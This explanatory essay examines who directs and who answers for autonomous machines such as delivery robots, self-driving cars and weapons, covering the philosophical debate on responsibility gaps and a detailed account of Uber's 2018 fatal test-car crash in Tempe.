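# Authority over autonomous machines: operators, manufacturers and lawmakers in driving, care and war

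## Who directs an autonomous machine, and who answers for it

An autonomous machine selects and carries out actions in its surroundings without a human command for each one. Driverless taxis, some care robots and some air-defence weapons fit this description to varying degrees. People still direct all of them. Someone starts the machine and may be able to stop it, a company writes and updates its software, and a legislature may have decided where it can go and how fast. It matters whose instruction prevails when these people want different things, and which of them has to answer when the machine hurts someone.

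### The parties

The operator is the human who directs or supervises the machine while it is in use, on site or remotely. The manufacturer is the company that designs, builds and updates it, sometimes with components from a separate supplier, such as an AI model. Lawmakers are elected legislatures, which set general limits, as distinct from the executive agencies and courts that apply their laws. These branches can disagree. In Minneapolis, Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed a council ordinance requiring a person inside every autonomous vehicle in operation, and in October 2026 the council tried and failed to override the veto, according to FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares* (2026).

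The machine itself cannot be held responsible, because current law does not recognise robots as legal persons, as Barfield, Weng and Pagallo point out in *Introduction to the Law, Policy, and Regulation for Human–Robot Interaction*. Some people are affected by the machine without directing it, such as a patient in a care home, a child with a talking toy or a pedestrian on a crossing. Some of them can ask the machine for things but may have no authority over it.

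A collision in Tallinn, the Estonian capital, involved nearly all of these parties. At about six in the evening on 26 October 2026, a delivery robot (a small wheeled vehicle that carries goods along pavements) entered a pedestrian crossing against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). Starship Technologies was both the manufacturer and the operator, according to *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* in the incident register The Machine Record. The Estonian parliament had opened the pavements to delivery robots years earlier, and the injured passengers had no part in that decision or the company's.

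### Authority, control, accountability and liability

Authority is the recognised right to give orders to a machine or to set limits on what it may do. Control is the ability to change what the machine does, with or without that right. The Estonian parliament has authority over every delivery robot on the country's pavements but cannot steer them. A hacker who takes over a robot controls it without authority. Anyone on the pavement also has limited control, since they can block a robot's path.

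Under the Estonian legal definition in Sõnaveeb's entry *robotliikuri juhtimine* ("controlling a delivery robot"), a person controls the robot by changing its speed or direction, directly or remotely. Setting a route or destination for a period when the robot travels without a driver's control also counts, but only to the extent that the robot acts on those commands. On a plain reading, an employee who sent the Tallinn robot over that junction controlled its route, but nobody controlled its entry on a red light unless someone was steering at the time.

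A separate definition makes the robot's "driver" the person or company that directly possesses it and uses it in traffic, as the law firm NJORD Law explains. A company can therefore be the driver of a robot even when no one commanded the particular movement it made. The robot itself cannot be a road user, because Riigikogu's *Road Traffic Act* (2010), in the version in force at the end of 2025, reserves that term for a person who takes part in traffic as a pedestrian or a driver.

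Accountability is the duty to explain what happened and to face consequences for it. *The Dawn of the AI Robots* (Tóth, Caruana and colleagues, 2022) adopts a definition in which people feel accountable when they must justify their conduct to someone who can reward or punish them. Starship explained the misread signal, attributing it to night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals. Whether the company faces consequences depends on others. A board member of the municipal transport company said that the police must establish what happened, including why the robot drove away.

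That last point is disputed. In *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, a report for the public broadcaster ERR, Loštšin (2026) writes that the robot left before the police arrived. Starship answered that its telemetry, the data a robot transmits about itself, placed the robot at a safe spot beside the road for several minutes after the crash. The published account does not make clear whether a remote employee or the robot's own software moved it there, which an investigator would need to know.

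Tóth and colleagues argue that accountability disperses as machines make more of the decisions and the moral stakes rise. Designers, users, companies and governments may each contribute to a harm at different times, in different places and within different organisations. The framework is conceptual and not based on measurements, but the mechanism is easy to recognise. In the extreme case, which philosophers call a responsibility gap, a machine causes harm and no human can fairly be held responsible.

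Liability is the narrower legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that a woman in Tempe, Arizona, has sued Starship, alleging that one of its robots knocked her down in the autumn of 2023 while she was working as a parking attendant. News of the suit came nearly three years after the alleged collision. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) also describes a cyclist in New Jersey who alleges that a robot hit him and intends to bring a lawsuit against Uber and an autonomous vehicle company. A company can end such a case by paying without publicly explaining what went wrong, and it may owe nothing even if it explains everything.

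### Orders, design and law

People direct a machine by giving it orders during use, building limits into its design, and setting general rules in law. A delivery robot's speed can be controlled in all three ways. Estonia's parliament allowed delivery robots on pavements at speeds of up to six kilometres per hour, according to Estonian World's *Estonia allows delivery robots on the sidewalks*. A manufacturer can write the same limit into the software, so that nobody in a control room can exceed it. A remote operator can slow the robot further when the pavement is crowded.

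Lawmakers have the most authority over an autonomous machine, followed roughly by manufacturers and then operators, because neither a manufacturer nor an operator may permit what the legislature has forbidden. However, this ranking is a poor guide to who controls the machine.

Lawmakers act slowly and in general terms. When Estonia's parliament adopted its rules in 2017, Starship's robots were already running in 16 countries and 59 cities, by the parliament's count. *New regulations could be coming for delivery robots in Miami-Dade County* (Cabrera, 2026) describes rules on speed, idling and where the robots may operate, which were still only proposals in November 2026. Rules this general do not settle how a camera should tell a red light from a glowing advertisement.

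The manufacturer can settle the question, or at least avoid it, much faster. After the Tallinn crash, Starship rerouted its robots away from the junction while it investigated. The Machine Record lists no documents from a regulator or court in the case. A software update can change every robot of a given model in the same way, including those whose operators never asked for the change.

The operator is closest to events and can respond to a particular bus or child. But the machine's design determines what she can see through its cameras, which buttons she can press and how many seconds she has to act. If the designers provided no way to stop the machine, her authority to stop it has little practical effect.

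Manufacturers also influence lawmakers. The Estonian parliament said it wanted to help innovative Estonian companies, including Starship, and passed the law by 86 votes to none. A legislature may legitimately support industry, and a unanimous vote is not evidence of improper pressure, but a machine that already existed still shaped the rules for it. In *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Tasioulas worries more generally that companies' own codes of ethics may overshadow democratically made law, and that the same companies have enough political influence to bend later laws in their favour. He distinguishes law, social morality and the choices of individuals and organisations, and sees no guarantee that there is a single best way to combine them.

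Some laws can take effect only if manufacturers design their machines to follow them. An Estonian amendment published in Riigi Teataja, the state gazette, lets the owner of a road restrict delivery robots, temporarily or permanently, for safety or public order. The restrictions must be available to the robots' users in machine-readable form. A city could thus close a street to robots by publishing data, without a company employee passing on the message, if the manufacturer has written software to read the data.

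### In, on and out of the loop

How much an operator can do depends on the role the machine's design gives her. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) sorted the forms of human control in United States defence and transport policy between 2012 and 2018 into two kinds. Direct control is the power to operate the machine or intervene in what it is doing. Indirect control, or control by design, consists of the testing, safeguards and programmed behaviour that give people grounds to trust the machine when nobody intervenes.

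Specialists grade direct control by the human's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a machine takes in information, decides and acts:

- With a human in the loop, a weapon fires only on a human command, and a car goes only where its driver steers it.
- With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can override it.
- With the human out of the loop, the machine selects and carries out its actions without human input.

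These labels can mislead. Firlej and Taeihagh imagine two weapons that each pick a specific target after a person has helped to frame the selection. Nobody can override Weapon A after that point, so the human is out of the loop. The operator of Weapon B can still veto the attack, but has very little time. She is formally on the loop, but her control over the weapon depends on how many seconds she has and whether anyone has told her when to use the veto. Being in the loop doesn't guarantee control either. An American delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons pointed out that an operator who approves each recommended strike by reflexively pressing a button exercises little judgment, if any.

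Indirect control does not rely on anyone's reflexes, but it is weaker when software keeps learning from experience, because engineers cannot test such software exhaustively. The two kinds of control are also not always used together. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons called for both, but it let officials waive the operator's power to intervene in cases of "urgent military operational need", which it did not define.

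The engineering body SAE (the Society of Automotive Engineers) grades the automation of road vehicles by how the car and the human divide the work of driving. At Level 2, the car can steer and manage its speed, but the human remains the driver and must supervise throughout. At Level 3, the driver may take hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals, but must take over when the car prompts them to. At Level 4, the car completes the driving task even if no human responds, but only in the conditions its makers designed it for.

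A skilful car can still have a low automation level. Tesla's Full Self-Driving system can manage most traffic situations by itself, but it is a Level 2 system. When Estonia recognised the system's Dutch approval, legal responsibility stayed with the driver, according to Estonian World's *Estonia approves Tesla's self-driving system for its roads*. Level 3 is awkward because a person who has stopped driving may have to start again at short notice. In 2020, Firlej and Taeihagh found it still unclear when the human should take back control and how the car should prompt them to do so.

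A remote operator who steers a single vehicle continuously is in the loop, while one who watches several and steps in when needed is supervising them. On 23 July 2026 a remotely operated taxi collided with a car in Tallinn, the first such accident in Estonia. *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) reports that legal experts considered existing traffic law flexible enough to cover these vehicles but acknowledged that wider use could expose gaps.

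### Asimov's law of obedience

The best-known rule about whose orders a machine should follow comes from a 1942 short story by Isaac Asimov, in which robots have three built-in laws. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two.

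The law of obedience does not specify which humans a robot must obey. Taken literally, it would give any passer-by the same authority over a delivery robot as the company that runs it, so a stranger could send the robot back before it had made its delivery. The exception for harm is unclear too. Tasioulas asks whether a robot bodyguard has "harmed" an assassin, in the relevant sense, if it injures him to protect an innocent person.

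Policymakers have nonetheless looked to Asimov's laws for guidance. According to Hedlund and Persson's *Who Should Obey Asimov's Laws of Robotics?* (2024), South Korean officials planned a robot ethics charter in 2007 that would reflect the laws, but a revised version from 2018 does not mention them. In 2016 the European Parliament suggested the laws as guiding principles for robots, but it was strongly criticised and did not return to the idea.

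Hedlund and Persson ask whether such laws would work better if they bound the people and companies that develop, build, market or use AI. They argue that responsibility requires awareness of what one is doing and some ability to make a difference, and that present-day robots lack these attributes. Their version of the Second Law makes AI developers responsible for ensuring that an algorithm obeys human orders. Applying it to a recommender algorithm, the kind of software that chooses what people see on social media, raises the question of whether the algorithm should obey its developer or its users. Users include hackers, who are good at concealing harmful purposes, so Hedlund and Persson narrow the law to orders from "authorised humans".

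This improves on Asimov because it puts the duty on someone who can carry it out, but it leaves the division of authority largely unsettled. Hedlund and Persson use "developer" for anyone involved in developing the system, which groups together parties whose interests may conflict. They also treat telling authorised from unauthorised users as a primarily technical task and assign it to the developer. Recognising an authorised person may well be a technical matter, but deciding who should be authorised is not. For a delivery robot, the candidates include the company's remote staff, the customer, the owner of the road, a police officer and a pedestrian shouting at it to stop. If the manufacturer alone decides which of them the robot should obey, it settles a question of authority on behalf of all the others.

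### Four questions for each case

The same four questions apply to a car, a care robot, a toy and a weapon.

1. Who could give the machine orders? This covers the people with a recognised right to command it and anyone else whose commands it would in fact have followed.
2. Who could stop it? The answer has to hold for the moment of danger, given the time and information that the person had.
3. Who set its limits? Some limits come from the manufacturer's design and others from law, and it matters who could change them later, and how quickly.
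4. Who answered afterwards? This concerns what actually happened: who gave an explanation, who paid and who faced punishment, whether or not they were the people who had been able to prevent the harm.

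## Does human supervision settle who is responsible?

Asking who answered for a harm assumes that somebody could. Some philosophers argue that learning machines make responsibility gaps unavoidable, meaning that nobody can answer for some of the harms they cause. Others reply that these machines work under human supervision, so the real difficulty is deciding which supervisor is responsible.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

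Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. The operator is responsible for the consequences of using a machine if it works as its manufacturer specified; otherwise, the manufacturer is responsible. The operating manual specifies what the machine will do, and so transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. Some manuals are unwritten. A man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

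Machines that keep learning while in use disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines office-tower lifts that learn the building's traffic patterns. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. No programmer told the lifts to do this. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the software will eventually achieve short average waits, but it could not have predicted this half-hour wait.

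Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies similar reasoning to weapons. In his example, an aircraft directed by a sophisticated AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. The system has not malfunctioned. It had reasons for the attack, perhaps a calculation that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

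Together the two papers support the following argument:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and having alternatives to choose from.
2. The designers of a learning machine cannot predict or control everything it does after it has learned from its surroundings.
3. The operator or commander does not determine the machine's particular actions by her orders, and often cannot supervise them.
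4. It makes no sense to hold the machine itself responsible.
5. Nobody else had enough control over the outcome either.
6. Therefore such machines will cause some harms for which it is not fair to hold anyone responsible.

Sparrow adds the principle that someone must be able to answer for each death in war, and concludes that armed forces should not use weapons that break it. Matthias, by contrast, thinks that modern societies cannot do without learning machines, and that morality and law will have to adapt. He later told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

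### Programmer, commander and machine

The case against blaming the programmer is that she can no longer write each instruction and find and correct each error, as she could in a conventional program. A neural network's "knowledge" is spread over a large matrix of numbers that nobody can read directly, so she can only run tests and observe the results. If the network also learns by trial and error while in service, she has to permit some errors, because the machine improves by making them. Sparrow compares programmers with parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home. He adds that if a manufacturer has told its customers that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the customers take on that risk.

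Matthias notes a weak point in his own argument. Even if the lift manufacturer isn't responsible for the executive's half-hour wait, it may be responsible for selling such lifts without an adequate warning in the manual, because it had full control over that decision. Much of the later debate concerns whether being responsible for such decisions is enough.

Matthias holds that an operator sometimes cannot supervise a machine. A person cannot follow sixteen lifts serving ninety floors in real time. A remote clinic uses a machine to diagnose lung cancer because it has no pathologist, and it would not need the machine if a pathologist were available to check every result.

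Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts this comparison for the weapons that existed when he wrote. He objects to extending it to future weapons that really choose their own targets, because the officer would be blamed for decisions she did not make. He thinks requiring a human to approve each attack would help only for a time, because combat is becoming too fast for human reactions, enemies will attack the radio link, and a force that requires approval will be at a disadvantage against one that does not. Schulzke answers in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already provides a way to assign responsibility for what such weapons do.

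The machine itself is the remaining candidate for responsibility. For Sparrow, holding someone responsible means treating them as deserving praise or blame, and so reward or punishment. Docking a robot's wages or damaging its parts would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that could move us to pity, or to remorse if it turned out to be innocent. He compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who act independently enough that their commanders do not fully control them but understand too little to deserve punishment.

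Sparrow's argument depends heavily on the idea that a weapon might "really" choose. He concedes that unpredictability is not enough, since artillery is unpredictable too, and says that what more is involved "must remain somewhat mysterious". Matthias doesn't need this idea, because his lifts simply run software that has changed since it left the factory. His argument is therefore harder to dismiss for machines in use today.

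### The retribution gap

A legislature could impose strict liability, which would make companies pay for any harm their machines do, even if no one was at fault. This would compensate victims, but Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues that it would leave a "retribution gap" that is much harder to close than the gap in compensation. Injured people tend to look for a culpable wrongdoer who deserves punishment. Robots will cause more injuries as they spread, but a robot is not an appropriate target of blame, and there may be no human who is one either.

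Perhaps a society that wanted less retribution would be better off. But people who want to punish someone, rightly or not, may blame whoever was closest to the machine. This is one way an operator becomes what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system she had little control over.

### Nyholm's supervised agents

Sven Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, thinks that worries about these gaps are mostly misplaced. He points out that being unable to predict a device does not excuse the person who uses it. If someone knowingly switches on a dangerous machine that runs on a randomising algorithm, he is responsible for the damage. A gap could open only if the machine were an agent acting independently of people, and Nyholm therefore asks what sort of agents today's machines are. He distinguishes several grades of agency, each within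 a limited domain such as traffic:

| Grade of agency | What it requires | Automated car | Small child | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Pursuing goals in response to the surroundings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Principled | Keeping to rules while doing so | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised and deferential | Acting under the watch of an authority who can stop the agent or take over | Yes | Yes | Yes, but can also act without supervision |
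| Responsible | Understanding criticism, and defending or changing one's conduct by giving reasons | No | No | Yes |

An automated car has basic and principled agency because it heads for a destination and follows traffic rules, but it cannot discuss whether it was right to overtake. It is supervised by a person on board who can take over, by engineers who monitor its performance and update it, or by both.

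Supervision alone doesn't make an action joint. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is acting on her own initiative. If her father tells her to rake the leaves and watches to make sure she does it properly, Nyholm regards the raking as something they do together, even though the child does most of the work. Cars resemble the child with the rake. They don't decide to go to the grocery shop or set their own safety standards, which come from designers and lawmakers. Military robots likewise pursue goals that commanding officers set, and the officers stop using the robots or ask the engineers to change them if they perform badly.

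The supervisor in such a partnership can be responsible even when the other partner does most of the work. Nyholm imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank on the adult's initiative. The child holds the gun and does nearly everything, while the adult supervises and would step in if necessary. The adult is plainly the one to blame. By the same reasoning, a person who supervises an automated car and would take over if needed is responsible for how it drives. If instead the company monitors the car's performance and keeps adjusting its software as the company sees fit, the people who make and update the car are mainly responsible.

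Google and Tesla took opposite positions on this question in 2016. Google accepted some of the responsibility after one of its test cars hit a bus in California in February. After a fatal crash in May, Tesla said that its customer was "always in control and responsible". Both companies promised to improve their cars.

To find out which humans are most responsible, Nyholm suggests asking:

- under whose supervision and control the machine is operating
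- who can start it, take it over or at least stop it
- whose preferences it follows in the way it moves or functions
- who is in the best position to observe what it does
- who understands, at least in outline, how it works

Ownership and professional roles also count. He limits the analysis to machines that people can stop and update, and allows that a machine beyond anyone's control might create a real gap in responsibility. He also says he has not settled how to divide responsibility when the answers point to different people.

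"Supervision" can describe both a driver with her hands near the wheel and an engineer who studies the crash data the following week, although the engineer can prevent only later accidents. Matthias could grant that engineers supervise the lifts in this second sense and still maintain that nobody controlled the half-hour wait. Nyholm would presumably reply that people answer for what they start and manage, whether or not they control each movement. This seems right for much of ordinary life, including managing employees. But it makes the supervisor responsible for running the machine, which does not by itself mean that she deserves blame for a particular injury.

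### Many people without a shared project

Roos de Jong (2019), in *The Retribution‑Gap and Responsibility‑Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, accepts that automated cars do not act independently of people, but she objects that Nyholm's questions may have conflicting answers. One person can stop the car, another can update it, and someone else is better placed to observe it. The owner chooses the destination in order to buy groceries, while the company's software determines how the car gets there. The owner and the programmers each have a partnership with the car but not with each other, and their interests may differ.

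A car's software may come from several firms with no common management, unlike a bank robber and his young accomplice, who have one plan and one leader. Even a full list of contributors might therefore not show who was in charge. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, in which a bad result comes from the acts of many people, none of whom caused it directly or intended it. De Jong doubts that everyone's small shares of blame would add up to what people think a death deserves. The shares may also be unfair. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, object that collective solutions can make someone answer for what her group did even though she meant no harm and was not careless.

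Nyholm has a fair answer to part of this. A dispute about which of five people is most responsible does not mean that nobody is, and he never claimed that the dispute would be easy. He could add that sharing blame does not divide it. If two engineers ignore the same warning, neither one's guilt is halved because the other ignored it too. But he has no good answer when all five behaved reasonably and the harm came from how their contributions combined. His questions would still identify five people, but de Jong is right that this does not show that any of them deserves punishment.

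### Partner or instrument

In *Instrumental Robots*, Sebastian Köhler (2020) grants that automated cars are supervised agents but denies that supervised agents are partners who act together with their supervisors. Two people who go for a walk together share an intention, unlike two strangers who happen to be walking side by side. On the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, which Köhler considers the most favourable to Nyholm, sharing this intention means that each person intends that they walk together, each intends to fit her own plans to the other's, and both know all this.

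A passenger and a car need not have a shared intention. The passenger intends to use the car to get home, and the car's software directs it to an address, but neither has to intend that "we" drive there. On rival accounts, a shared intention requires mutual obligations or is a basic feature of biological minds, which excludes the car from the start. Treating the passenger as the boss and the car as a subordinate does not help, because people who act together under a boss must still have a common intention.

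Köhler argues instead that people use these machines as instruments, as they use trained animals. Someone who breeds and sells guard dogs must train them well, make sure that a handler can control them, and warn buyers of the dangers. The handler must keep the dog from harming bystanders and must not use it where the risk is too great. Whoever neglects these duties is responsible for the resulting harm. The duties are stricter for AI because designers have more control over software than breeders have over dogs. They still apply when a machine is unpredictable, since it is reckless to send out an armed robot without being able to tell how it will carry out its task.

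Nyholm could reply that he uses "collaboration" in a less demanding sense than Bratman does. He defines agency by what an agent can do, and a machine that carries out someone's goal under her authority may be a partner in that sense. He could also point out that Köhler keeps Nyholm's questions and describes them as exactly what one would ask to find out who is responsible when an instrument has caused harm. So in most cases the two agree about who is responsible, though they give different reasons.

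The instrument model is nonetheless less exposed to de Jong's objection, because a breeder and a handler can each have duties without sharing a project. On this model, Köhler says, if the risk was low and everyone took due care, the injury was an accident, nobody is responsible, and there is no gap to worry about. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke think that views like this play down the problem. Against a related proposal, which excuses harms from machines whose overall risk is acceptably low, they argue that an employee who makes few mistakes is no less to blame when he does wrong. The comparison is not quite fair, because the employee has done wrong, whereas nobody has in Köhler's accidents.

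### Meaningful human control

Instead of looking for someone to blame afterwards, engineers might design machines so that gaps do not arise. "Meaningful human control" began as a demand in the debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, turned it into a philosophical account that also applies to self-driving cars. They set two conditions:

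- Tracking: the machine must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- Tracing: it must always be possible to trace the outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation, someone who is in a position to understand the machine.

Neither condition requires a person at the controls. A delivery robot that brakes for a child without a command is tracking a reason its designers and operators share. A weapon whose operator approves every strike by reflex has a human in the loop but may fail both conditions. "Control" here therefore covers more than the ability to change what a machine is doing at a given moment.

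The tracking condition raises the question of whose reasons count. An operator may want a parcel delivered by six, her employer wants to make a profit, and the public wants safe pavements. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio order such reasons by distance, from the operator's immediate plans to the norms of society. This gives lawmakers a role in control as well as authority. When a robot keeps to Estonia's limit of six kilometres per hour although its operator is in a hurry, it is responding to a reason that parliament put into law. The order does not rank reasons by importance, though, so someone still has to decide which prevail when they conflict.

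### A delivery robot the day after an update

Suppose a courier company runs delivery robots bought from a manufacturer. An operator at the company watches six of them on her screens and can stop any of them remotely. One night, without telling the company or the operator, the manufacturer installs an update that lets the robots come closer to pedestrians before slowing down. The next afternoon, one of her robots knocks down an elderly man. The operator had seen him on her screen but left the robot alone because it had always slowed in time.

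On Matthias's view of ordinary machines, the manufacturer is responsible, because the operator's control depended on knowing what the robot would do and the update made her manual wrong. The answer is less simple if no programmer chose the shorter distance. For example, the update might contain a newly trained neural network that leaves less room around people in dark coats, for reasons no test revealed. Matthias would then see a responsibility gap for the injury itself. But the manufacturer still had full control over its decisions to replace the software overnight and to say nothing.

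Sparrow's argument hardly applies, because a delivery robot does not choose its targets in any strong sense. The robot is more like an artillery shell, in that whoever sends it out accepts the risk. But the courier company had accepted only the risks of the robot as it was the day before.

Nyholm's questions point to different parties, as de Jong predicted. The operator was watching the robot and could stop it. The manufacturer's preferences determined how the robot moved near people, and the manufacturer understood the change and could reverse it. Nyholm offers no rule for weighing these answers. Köhler's model does better because it focuses on what each party owed the others. The manufacturer resembles a trainer who takes a guard dog back for a night, teaches it new habits and returns it without telling the handler. The manufacturer broke a duty to warn, but the operator broke no duty unless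 she had already noticed the robot behaving oddly that morning.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke would hold the user responsible instead. In their view, a machine has no right of its own to act freely in society. It can act only under the right of the person who uses it to pursue her goals, so she must answer for what it does. The user here is presumably the courier company, which profits from the deliveries, rather than its employee. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke argue that their rule would indirectly push manufacturers to make safer machines. That is plausible if customers can find out about updates and refuse them, but this company could do neither.

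The robot does badly on the tracking condition. Its behaviour reflected the manufacturer's reason for the change, perhaps faster deliveries, but not the operator's plan, which relied on the old distance, or the public's interest in safe pavements. The tracing condition is easier to meet, perhaps too easy. It requires at least one human who understands the machine, and an engineer at the manufacturer may qualify even though the only person able to stop the robot that afternoon did not understand it. For a machine that depends on live supervision, it would make sense to require that the supervisor understand it.

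In *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, Seumas Miller (2025) argues that people have causal control over a robot but not institutional authority, because it cannot recognise a duty or justify its conduct. Two robots could carry a piano to a truck together, but neither could hold a position in an institution as an employee does, with duties and superiors to answer to. When a robot replaces a courier, the courier's duty to look out for pedestrians does not pass to it, and only its operators, designers and owners can be accountable for what it does. This gives a reason to reject a manufacturer's defence that the robot departed from its instructions, as a human courier might. It also weakens Nyholm's description of robots as deferential.

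In another version of the case, the manufacturer had tested the update thoroughly and announced it, the operator had read the announcement, and the man was still hurt through a very unlikely combination of events. Köhler treats this as an accident that calls for nothing further. Max Parks (2025), in *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, reaches a different verdict. He starts from the ethics of care, which judges conduct by how well people notice and meet one another's needs, and holds that some person or institution must still be able to explain what happened, apologise and repair the harm. If nobody can, the injured man has suffered a further wrong. The robot would therefore need to keep a record from which someone could reconstruct the collision. An apology may satisfy the man more than an insurance payment would, but it will not close Danaher's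 retribution gap if he wants to see somebody punished.

Parks also wants users to hear about a system's priorities in everyday language. Lawmakers could require the operator to confirm that she understands any update affecting safety before it takes effect. This would make supervision more effective but also shift responsibility towards the operator. If she had dismissed a clear notice about the shorter distance without reading it, she would bear much of the blame for the man's injury. She would bear less if the manufacturer had sent her forty such notices that month.

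## Two fatal crashes: the Uber test driver and the Tesla owner

In March 2018 a car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Thirteen months later, a Tesla with its Autopilot system switched on killed a young woman in Key Largo, Florida. Both cars had a driver who was supposed to watch the road. The Uber driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down at a phone, and the Tesla driver, George McGee, was looking for a phone he had dropped. Vasquez was convicted of a crime, while prosecutors declined to charge Uber. A Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, although it put most of the fault on McGee.

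### Six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 on a Sunday evening, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road more than a hundred metres from the nearest crosswalk. A Volvo XC90 was approaching at about 44 miles per hour (71 km/h). Uber had fitted it with an experimental system that did all the driving on routes the company had mapped, and Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's own data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

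| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | What the car and driver did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Not yet detected | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Car continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, standing still | No change |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, standing still | No change |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | No change |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | No change |
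| 2.6 | Bicycle, standing still | No change |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | No change |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | System plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, directly in the car's path | Too late to steer around; a one-second delay on braking begins |
| About 1 | Bicycle | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Delay ends, an alert sounds and the system plans to slow gradually |
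| 0.02 | Bicycle | Vasquez takes the wheel at 39 mph |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Herzberg died at the scene.

The sensors worked, and the system had more than five seconds to respond. But Uber's engineers had not designed it to anticipate pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had also designed it to discard an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification. The software therefore treated a woman walking steadily from left to right as a series of new objects, most of them either standing still or travelling along the neighbouring lane. Uber did train its human operators to look out for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course.

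Uber deliberately delayed braking because it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake violently for nothing. When avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the system waited one second before braking so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. The car travelled nearly 19 metres in that time. The system would then brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would slow the car gradually and sound an alert, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

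The Volvo also had its own factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber had set both to switch off whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. With the factory system on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but an independent track test with a dummy also found that the standard car either avoided the collision or slowed substantially. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency, worked with Volvo on a rule for ranking the commands, and left the factory braking on, all of which it could have done earlier.

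### The driver's part

While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. One lap earlier, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

Accounts still differ on what the Uber test driver was looking at. She told investigators she had been using the tablet on which operators logged unusual events, but its records showed no activity at the time. According to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), her lawyers later said she was reading a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If that is true, she was still not watching the road,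 but Uber's communications were part of the distraction. She pleaded guilty, so the two accounts were never tested at trial.

The Uber test driver could probably have prevented the death. The streetlights were bright enough, nothing blocked her view, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to begin responding. So she had more than nominal control over the car, and a touch on the brake or steering wheel would have disengaged the system at once.

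### Uber's safeguards and Arizona's rules

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other recorded anything unusual on a laptop. The company then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars with the same staff. The job now required the operator to look away from the road sometimes, and she no longer had a colleague beside her who might notice a hazard or object if she watched a television show.

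A camera in the car recorded the driver's face, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. The company retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department or dedicated safety manager.

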